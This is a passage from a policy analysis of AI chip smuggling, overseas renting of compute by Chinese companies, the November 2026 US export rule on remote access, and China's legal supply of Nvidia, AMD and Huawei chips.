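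The three estimates are much less independent than they look. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, including the range for the number of dealers in 2024. All three rely heavily on press investigations, and the two later estimates also use the Super Micro charges. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to those charges alone. The agreement between the estimates therefore mainly reflects shared evidence and similar methods.

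CNAS deserves some credit for its account of how the smuggling worked. Its model included cloud companies set up as fronts in third countries, which would buy large volumes of servers from manufacturers and send some to China. CNAS published this nine months before the Super Micro charges, in which prosecutors describe a similar scheme.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion gap were all smuggled servers, bought at the price Company-1 paid per unit of compute, about 180,000 H100e would have passed through Malaysia alone. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because two countries can value the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from. The gap may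 also include chips that Epoch AI had already counted, such as those missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports a much higher estimate, which SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, and says the US Commerce Department came to a similar conclusion. It has not explained its method or given a number of chips. Tom's Hardware divided the power by the rating of a single chip, which gives about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. Those would be about 3.4 million or 2.1 million H100e, both above Epoch AI's upper limit. But a server draws much more power than its GPUs alone. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers eight-H200 servers that draw 10 kilowatts each, the total is about 1.2 million H100e, within Epoch AI's range. The SemiAnalysis figure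 may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

### Rented compute and other omissions

Epoch AI counts only chips that smugglers physically moved into China. Its largest omission is compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates this at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and puts all the compute available to China at about 2.8 million. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips are about a quarter of the compute inside China but only 16 per cent of what Chinese companies can use. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on how much compute Chinese models require, also arrived at about 2.8 million. That supports the total but is little evidence of how much of it is smuggled.

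H100e also does not measure how useful the chips are to their new owners. Nvidia will not service smuggled hardware, and ChinaTalk questions how much of it can work in large clusters. Chips that arrive a few dozen at a time are much less useful for training a frontier model than thousands that arrive together. But the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases involve large numbers of complete servers, and some restricted hardware has ended up in professional data centres. In November 2026 a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. Bloomberg found the rack's serial number in the loan documents, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

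### Growth from 2024 to 2025

By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The average smuggled chip became about 1.8 times as fast as Blackwell chips replaced older ones, so smugglers could have brought in much more compute without expanding their operations nearly as much. The ranges for the two years overlap a good deal, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

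Epoch AI's estimate is poor evidence of how quickly smuggling responded to each rule. Its quarterly figures for 2024 divide the annual total according to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, so their rise through the year is an assumption. For 2025, Epoch also assumed the effect of the H20 ban, by letting dealers in its model sell more during the ban.

The press reports are better evidence of how quickly smuggling grows. In late 2023 CNAS thought there was little smuggling. By July 2024, nine months after the United States banned exports of the A800 and H800 to China, journalists could find dozens of dealers. The $1 billion of sales in spring 2025 is harder to interpret. Dealers could evidently supply large orders immediately, but the B200s that buyers most wanted had always been illegal to export to China without a licence, and the H20 rule did not change that. Some smugglers may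 also have been hurrying to buy in Southeast Asia before exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule in mid-May. The US government dropped that rule just before the deadline.

### Estimates for 2026

No one seems to have published an estimate for 2026 based on that year's cases. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumed smugglers would take 4 per cent of the chips American companies planned to produce, or 276,000 chips. These are almost certainly B300-equivalents, since the Hudson Institute gives the Institute for Progress's production forecast as 6.89 million B300-equivalents, and 4 per cent of that is 276,000. At about 2.3 H100e each, they would total roughly 630,000 H100e, nearly as much in one year as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling before that year.

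This is an assumption, and it makes the estimate of smuggling rise automatically with American production. Another forecast put the combined total of smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad at only about 48,000 B300-equivalents. That forecast had legal H200s supplying most of China's new compute, but China has since held back from buying them, which may have left smugglers with more customers.

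Smugglers kept trying, and Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport in June, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), and another 30 in October, Mint reports. Officials said only that both shipments were bound for another Asian country.

Prices suggest that smugglers were not meeting demand. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 allow for resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times the original price. By November 2026, sellers in China were asking up to $3 million for a B300 server that costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to a New York Post report relayed by 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*. Stricter enforcement could have caused this rise by reducing supply, but so could growing demand, even if smugglers were delivering more chips than before.

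## Rented chips in Southeast Asia and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad and use them remotely, without having to smuggle them into China. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e rented abroad is more than twice its estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Exporters and their lawyers generally treated renting as lawful until November 2026, when BIS restricted large rentals and claimed that some of them had been unlawful for three years.

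### How renting works

Neoclouds are companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power. A neocloud in Malaysia or Thailand imports servers, installs them in a data centre and gives its customers accounts. An engineer in Beijing can then upload code and training data, run the job and download the finished model. At one byte per parameter, a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes and can be downloaded in about an hour and a half at one gigabit per second.

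Chinese companies found this route early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a blacklisted speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. As the United States tightened its rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). S&P Global, a financial data company, estimates that Chinese firms lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Their share of the AI chips there may differ, because data centres also house ordinary servers.

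Since 2023 American rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS had not expressly told exporters that the requirement covered chips a Malaysian company would own and a Chinese company would use. So a Chinese company apparently could not buy a B200 in Johor but could rent one there indefinitely.

### Moonshot's chips in Thailand

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, of using restricted chips abroad. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably to train its Kimi models. Moonshot did not comment at the time, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026).

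If "acquired" means that Moonshot bought the servers, the sale needed an American licence even though the servers were in Thailand. If it means that Moonshot rented time on servers owned by a Thai company, it was much less clear that anyone had broken a rule.

Moonshot kept looking for chips after the accusation. Four unnamed sources told CNBC it had tried to rent Blackwell chips in European data centres, and one source mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve its model to users, while a third said it was also interested in training. None said Moonshot had signed a deal.

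It did reportedly sign one in Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) relays a report in The Information that Moonshot had agreed to rent a cluster of B300s, which could have begun operating as early as 2027. Moonshot withdrew after BIS issued the November rule, which banned such rentals. It had agreed to pay about 50 per cent of the price in advance, compared with the typical 15 per cent or so. That may show how badly it needed the chips, but CNBC attributes similar terms in Europe to neoclouds and their lenders wanting protection against a possible US ban.

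### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. The 2023 rule required a licence for these purchases, but exporters were unsure whether BIS had suspended that requirement when it gave up the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms bought chips over the following year.

BIS answered the question in guidance dated 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS's promise not to enforce that rule did not affect it. The promise covered only restrictions based on the country receiving the chips, in deals that involved no Chinese-owned company.

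Subsidiaries were unlikely to get a licence. The January 2026 rule that eased direct sales to China kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026). BIS might therefore approve an H200 for a company in Shenzhen and refuse the same chip to that company's office in Kuala Lumpur.

The May guidance let installed chips keep running, including those that subsidiaries had bought during the year of confusion. The November rule probably ends that permission for large sites, because it requires a licence for existing data centres that provide a lot of compute to Chinese companies.

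### The data-centre licence

BIS announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale took this unusual statement as a sign that the government had been divided over whether to issue the rule.

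Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to Chinese companies. The same applies if the centre serves companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or the other countries in Country Group D:5. A supplier counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the centre meets these conditions. BIS reviews applications case by case.

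BIS calculates the aggregate by adding up the TPP of the chips that these companies can use at one data centre or across linked ones. According to WilmerHale, a data centre's other capacity does not count, and two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit. TPP measures speed, so the limit is the same whether a customer rents the chips for a week or a year.

The National Law Review has worked out how many chips it takes to exceed the limit. One fewer gives the most that a data centre can provide without a licence under this part of the rule:

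| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips below the limit | Combined 8-bit speed, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | about 760 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | about 500 |

The limit is tighter for the B300 because its TPP reflects its very high 4-bit speed. Nvidia also sells B300s in racks of 72, and three racks are just under the limit.

The threshold is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, while 757 H100s need little more than one megawatt, not counting cooling.

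### Customer checks and existing services

Before shipping, a seller must now obtain enough information about how the data centre screens its customers to show BIS that the seller had no reason to suspect a prohibited use. The screening has to cover direct and indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company cannot hide behind a spin-off. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

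BIS also wants sellers to look beyond the company that rents the chips. A sale can need a licence if the exporter has reason to know that a firm from a permitted country will rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These checks could catch the kind of shell companies used in the smuggling cases, but only if a seller or data centre can find out who controls a customer.

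The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts providing Chinese companies with compute above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its approval (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", in wording quoted by Morrison Foerster.

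It is unclear what law an operator would break by missing the deadline. WilmerHale found that the rule does not identify the prohibition from which the licence would exempt the operator. In practice, the main threat may be that BIS cuts off the operator's supply of new chips. That threat is serious for a neocloud that plans to expand, but much less so for a company that has bought all the chips it intends to use.

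BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The chips must serve no other purpose, the system must not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement. BIS will have trouble checking from Washington that the chips are used for nothing else, because a GPU that ranks videos can train a language model at other times.

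### Licences for five countries

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they shipped and to whom. (Chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence as well, with an exception for approved companies.)

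Bloomberg had already reported a draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. The government intended that draft to stop smuggling, and took another 16 months to issue a rule.

American cloud companies in Johor can therefore import chips more easily than their local competitors, but they are still subject to the limit on renting to Chinese customers. Data centres in the United States fall outside the limit because their chips are not exported, so a Chinese company could in principle rent in Virginia instead. American officials would at least find it much easier to investigate or stop the rental there.

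### What 757 H100s can do

DeepSeek-V3's published training took 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 757 chips, the same work would take

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours,

or about five months. So a Chinese company could rent less than the limit and still repeat the training of the model that made DeepSeek famous. It would need more chips or more time for the experiments that led up to that run.

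Better algorithms will make the allowance more useful. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, as Gregory Allen of CSIS estimated, then by the end of 2026 a model as good as V3 would need about a ninth of the compute V3 used. The 757 chips could then train it in about two and a half weeks. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to deny China a particular capability.

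But V3 dates from December 2024, and 757 H100s are a very small cluster for 2026. They are less than 0.4 per cent of the 200,000 that xAI had in early 2025. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need more than five years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The 8,000 Blackwell chips that Moonshot reportedly wanted in Europe would be 24 times the limit if they were B200s and 36 times if they were B300s. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from legally training a frontier model at one foreign data centre without a licence.

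### Splitting the work

A company could try to rent chips from many data centres, each below the limit. But BIS counts data centres together if they are linked, even if only digitally. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as networked so that they share resources and balance workloads as a whole. An operator that provides 757 H100s at each of ten sites on one network therefore cannot count the sites separately.

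Ten unrelated operators could probably rent one customer more chips between them than the limit allows. The limit applies to a data centre or a linked group, and the law firms describe no separate limit on how much one customer may rent in total. Each operator would know about its own contract and have no reason to add up the others.

Whether this is useful depends on the work. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so training across distant sites is slow, and connecting the sites might make them count as linked. Serving users is much easier to divide. A server with eight H200s has enough memory for a copy of a model the size of V3, and that copy can answer questions without exchanging data with other copies. Two of CNBC's sources said serving users was Moonshot's main reason for wanting chips in Europe. A laboratory could also run separate experiments at different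 sites.

Moonshot would need about 24 unlinked data centres to rent 8,000 B200s this way, which would be a nuisance but probably manageable for a determined company. Moving all 1.03 million H100e of rented compute below the limit would take more than 1,300 sites, which seems unrealistic. In Malaysia or Thailand, a local operator would also need a licence to import its chips, however few it rented to Chinese customers. A large rental is therefore easiest to split up in countries where BIS doesn't require this licence, including most of Europe. BIS could make splitting rentals harder by requiring data centres everywhere to report their Chinese customers, so that it could add up the totals itself.

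### Was renting already illegal?

BIS says some of these rentals were unlawful long before November. It argues that the 2023 rule's phrase "for an entity" always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company. It says this includes cases where the company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half the compute. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as advising companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

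If BIS is right, anyone who knowingly exported chips to a Malaysian data centre for one large Chinese tenant may have violated American law. A data centre where no Chinese company used more than half the compute would generally be safe under the old rule, even if its Chinese customers together used most of it.

The main difficulty for BIS is its own earlier advice. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley concludes that before November 2026 American export controls did not stop data centres from selling remote access to customers who could not receive the chips.

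Later guidance is also awkward for BIS, because exporters could easily have inferred from it that ordinary commercial rentals were allowed. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS said that selling chips to cloud providers could require a licence if the exporter knew that someone would use the chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Other law firms describe the old rules similarly, with varying confidence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a gap that had let foreign users access American computing power. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says only that the old rules "arguably did not prevent" such access. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past data centres "contestable", and the National Law Review ridicules the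 idea that the prohibition had always existed.

BIS can reasonably reply that the 2009 opinion concerned a service, whereas the 2023 rule controls the export of hardware. Shipping 1,000 GPUs to Johor because a Chinese company has ordered a data centre there is an export, even if renting out a computer might not be. This argument is strongest where the Chinese customer arranged the purchase, and weakest where a neocloud bought chips for the general market and a Chinese company later became its largest customer.

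The claim makes it risky for data centre operators to apply for a licence before February, because they have to tell BIS about their Chinese customers and so could give it evidence against themselves or their suppliers. Operators that do not apply may lose access to new chips. Some may prefer to drop their Chinese customers before the deadline and not apply.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on a clearer legal basis. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology through internet and cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that two Republican senators, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats,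 Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, backed a matching bill. The Senate had not yet voted on it when BIS issued its rule.

BIS had asked Congress to pass the bill. WilmerHale thinks BIS apparently believed then that it needed a change in the law, and doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule without one. A data-centre company that challenged the rule would cite BIS's earlier support for the bill, though an agency may support a bill to remove doubt about powers it thinks it already has.

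If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in both chambers. BIS is accepting comments on its rule until 19 January and could still change it. A law would settle the question of authority, but it would not make it easier to identify who owns the customers.

### Malaysia, Nvidia and China

Malaysia had begun to tighten its own supervision the week before the American rule, when its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two figures. A company that imports 10,000 servers but uses only enough electricity for 1,000 has probably stored the rest or sent them elsewhere.

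Such records would help American investigators, but Malaysia earns money from data centres and their Chinese tenants. The US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions, Entity List designations and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Those threats may secure cooperation or persuade governments that relying on American chips is risky.

In early November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had taken a smaller step, asking cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to customers outside China. An Nvidia spokesman responded that the United States could not win the AI race if the world's infrastructure depended on foreign chips.

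A data centre that follows Nvidia's request stays under the 50 per cent share in BIS's reading of the old rule, but it can far exceed the new limit. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, which is about 78 million TPP, or more than six times the limit. Nvidia's request would therefore have allowed almost any rental that BIS now wants to review, if the data centre was large enough.

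China's government has increased demand for rented chips by limiting lawful purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Beijing blocked H200s at the border to protect Chinese chipmakers, so companies that wanted the best hardware had to look abroad. Beijing could tolerate this because Chinese labs could still use Nvidia's chips while Huawei kept its customers at home. The November rule puts that arrangement at risk, and Beijing may now have to choose between letting in more American chips and leaving its labs short of compute.

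### Renting compared with smuggling

Rented chips are usually more useful than smuggled ones, because they come in large working clusters with Nvidia's support and without black-market prices.

But the customer can lose access to rented chips at any time. Moonshot's Indonesian deal fell through within days of the rule, before the cluster had begun operating. A smuggled server in Shanghai will keep running regardless of what rules BIS publishes. Renting therefore gave the United States some leverage over Chinese laboratories, as long as it was willing to cut off their access.

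Chinese laboratories will keep the experience and finished models they gained from rented chips during the three years of uncertainty after 2023, even if they lose access to those chips. A company that trained a model in Thailand, for example, has its own copy and can run it in China on other chips.

By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e in all. If they lost everything they rented, they would have about 1.8 million left, and the American advantage in compute would grow about 1.6-fold. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, that would add about four months to the American lead. The effect will probably be smaller, because BIS may grant some licences and companies will split up some rentals or replace them with smuggled and Chinese chips.

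Those months would come fairly soon, because a ban on renting takes away chips that are already in use, while a ban on selling has no effect until a laboratory would have bought and installed the chips. If data centres stop serving Chinese customers by February 2027 and a new model takes 6 to 18 months to develop, the effect on Chinese models should appear between August 2027 and August 2028. That is early enough to matter for Anthropic's plan, though four months is a small part of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

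The rule could also increase smuggling. Laboratories that can no longer rent will pay more for chips inside China, and an operator with a half-built data centre and no tenant might sell its servers to them, though demand for AI compute is high enough that most operators should find other customers. The licences for Malaysia, Thailand and their neighbours will not stop someone from secretly moving servers already there.

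### The four dates for each case

BIS took about three years to act on chip renting after it was first reported, partly because it had long advised that its rules did not cover computing services. It closed the subsidiary route in about a year, mainly by restating an existing requirement.

| Case | Rule began | Use reached scale | Detected | Route closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from foreign data centres | November 2026; BIS says the 2023 rule already covered companies using more than half of a data centre's compute | By the end of 2025, on ChinaTalk's estimate | By 2023, in the case of iFlyTek | 19 November 2026 for new supplies above the limit; 17 February 2027 for existing services without a licence |
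| Purchases by overseas subsidiaries | November 2023 | After May 2025; size not established | By May 2026 | 31 May 2026, with installed chips still running |
| Moonshot in Thailand | 2023 if it bought the servers; disputed if it rented them | Not established | July 2026, when the White House made its claim public | Not established; existing rentals above the limit need a licence by 17 February 2027 |

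## The H20, the H200 and Huawei's own chips: China's legal supply

By ChinaTalk's figures, 2.8 million H100e of compute was available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Nearly half of it came from foreign chips they had bought legally and from Chinese-made chips. The legally bought foreign chips made up more than 460,000 H100e. Subtracting these, the rented chips and the smuggled chips from the total leaves roughly 860,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips.

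Some of the Chinese-made chips depended on evasion too. Huawei produced about 580,000 H100e in late 2024 and 2025, and most of that output probably contains the TSMC dies that Huawei allegedly bought through Sophgo. Without those chips, the share that needed no evasion falls to about a quarter.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits. It cut the H100's calculating speed by 85 per cent but kept the memory fast, because the limits did not cover memory. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, and the H100 about 3,300. A chip has to read a model's active parameters from memory for each token it generates, so memory speed often determines how fast the model can answer. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 37 gigabytes of active parameters, the reading alone would take about 9 milliseconds per token on the H20 and 11 on the H100.

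Chinese companies imported about $18 billion worth of H20s, or nearly 1.5 million chips by ChinaTalk's count. These amount to only about 224,000 H100 equivalents, but that figure understates how useful they are for serving users.

The H20 could also train models. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. He cited Tencent's reported use of H20s to train a large model, on a cluster that may have been big enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules. Moolenaar wanted export limits to be based on the best chip China could make in volume, so that American companies could sell chips only slightly better than that.

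The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump, warning that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion. In July the government let sales resume, and it then announced it would take 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. In October Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. But the market research firm IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped to China in 2025, 55 per cent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. That exceeds ChinaTalk's count of H20s, so IDC probably included weaker cards.

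### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the terms into its rule of January 2026:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just meets the first limit, while the B200 exceeds both.
- It must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design another chip for China to fit the limits.
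- The seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders, and that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

The easier terms cover only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to go to America first to qualify. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the US government collects a 25 per cent tariff on these imports but exempts chips for American data centres. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this tariff is a tax on imports.

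CNAS (2026) estimated that the volume cap would allow China to buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. It put Nvidia's H200 sales at 2 million, 85 per cent of them to American customers. The cap is half of those American sales, or 850,000 chips, and AMD's chips would make up the rest.

### 879,000 approvals

The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called it "astonishing"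 that such companies received more than 30 per cent of the approvals.

The approved chips come to at least 879,000 H100e, a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, adding these chips to China's 2.8 million H100e would shorten the American lead by about two and a half months. Adding the full 3.4 million would have shortened it by about seven months.

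But few of the approved chips reached China. In May, Reuters reported that about ten companies had approval but none had received a chip (cited in Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent took the first known deliveries in August.

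In the latest figure available, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. That covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At about $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, roughly 9 per cent of the number approved and an eighth of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. This fits a Reuters report that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

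Another 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to the same report, in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 H200s would be worth about $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sales, or Reuters' two sources may have been wrong.

### Beijing's permission

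An American licence lets a company sell, but the Chinese customer also needs Beijing's permission to import. In July The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies import a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips where possible.

Beijing also required most of each company's licensed chips to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026). Hong Kong was the obvious place for them but lacks the electricity. In servers that draw 10 kilowatts for every eight chips, 600,000 H200s would need about 750 megawatts, not counting cooling.

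On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume. The House committee published its records two days later. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing in December, its chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

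Chinese companies have also turned to weaker chips that US rules allow them to buy. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is nearly twice what Chinese companies spent on H20s. If Nvidia delivers the cards and Beijing lets them in, they could become China's largest legal source of foreign compute, though they would probably be poorly suited to training large models.

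### The case for selling

Trump said H200 sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). His reasoning is close to Huang's argument for keeping China dependent on American chips.

Chinese developers depended on Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is a large part of the reason. Developers often describe Huawei's alternative as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has had to send engineers to Baidu, Tencent and others to help them move their programs to it. Each company that moves helps to test Huawei's software and has less reason to return to Nvidia. Selling American chips to China would slow this process.

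Beijing, however, is trying to choose which chips the country depends on. If it admits H200s only for training, Chinese laboratories would get American chips for the work Huawei's chips do worst. Huawei would keep its customers for running trained models, where Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* describes Chinese chips as real competition. The United States would then be helping Chinese laboratories without taking much business from Huawei.

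Supporters of sales also say that Chinese revenue pays for American research. The $2.4 billion is only 5 or 6 per cent of Nvidia's average quarterly data-centre revenue in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, based on figures compiled by Epoch AI. While Nvidia can sell nearly every chip it makes, a ban costs it less than the value of the lost Chinese orders, because it can sell to other buyers instead. The argument about research funding was stronger for the H20, which brought in much more money and which few buyers outside China would have wanted.

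### The case against

The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is one generation old but far from obsolete. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips, and that developers had typically used each chip generation to train frontier models for about four years.

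Making H200s for China could also delay newer chips for American customers, because the H200 and B200 use the same type of memory stack. IFP estimated that if suppliers could not make more of this memory, every 100,000 H200s made for China would delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing speed of those H200s. Sellers must certify that they are not delaying American orders, but officials would have trouble checking this while memory is scarce. H200s from existing stock, which Nvidia planned to use for its first shipments, would not cause such delays.

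Opponents also object that China's military could use the chips. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military* quotes a letter in which Representative Gregory Meeks noted that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications". Customer checks offer limited protection because BIS cannot easily inspect the chips once they are in China.

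The evidence from 2026 favours opponents of the sales. The sales were meant to reduce demand for Huawei's chips, but the 910C sold out anyway, and a memory shortage seems to have limited Huawei's output more than weak demand did. More H200s would mostly have added to China's compute, though they might also have kept Huawei's prices lower and left it less money for later chips.

### Huawei, SMIC and memory

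Huawei delivered about 812,000 of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese companies supplied in 2025, according to IDC. Its 910C is nominally about three-quarters as fast as Nvidia's H100, but in DeepSeek's tests it reached closer to 60 per cent of the H100's speed. Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips and uses nearly four times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware).

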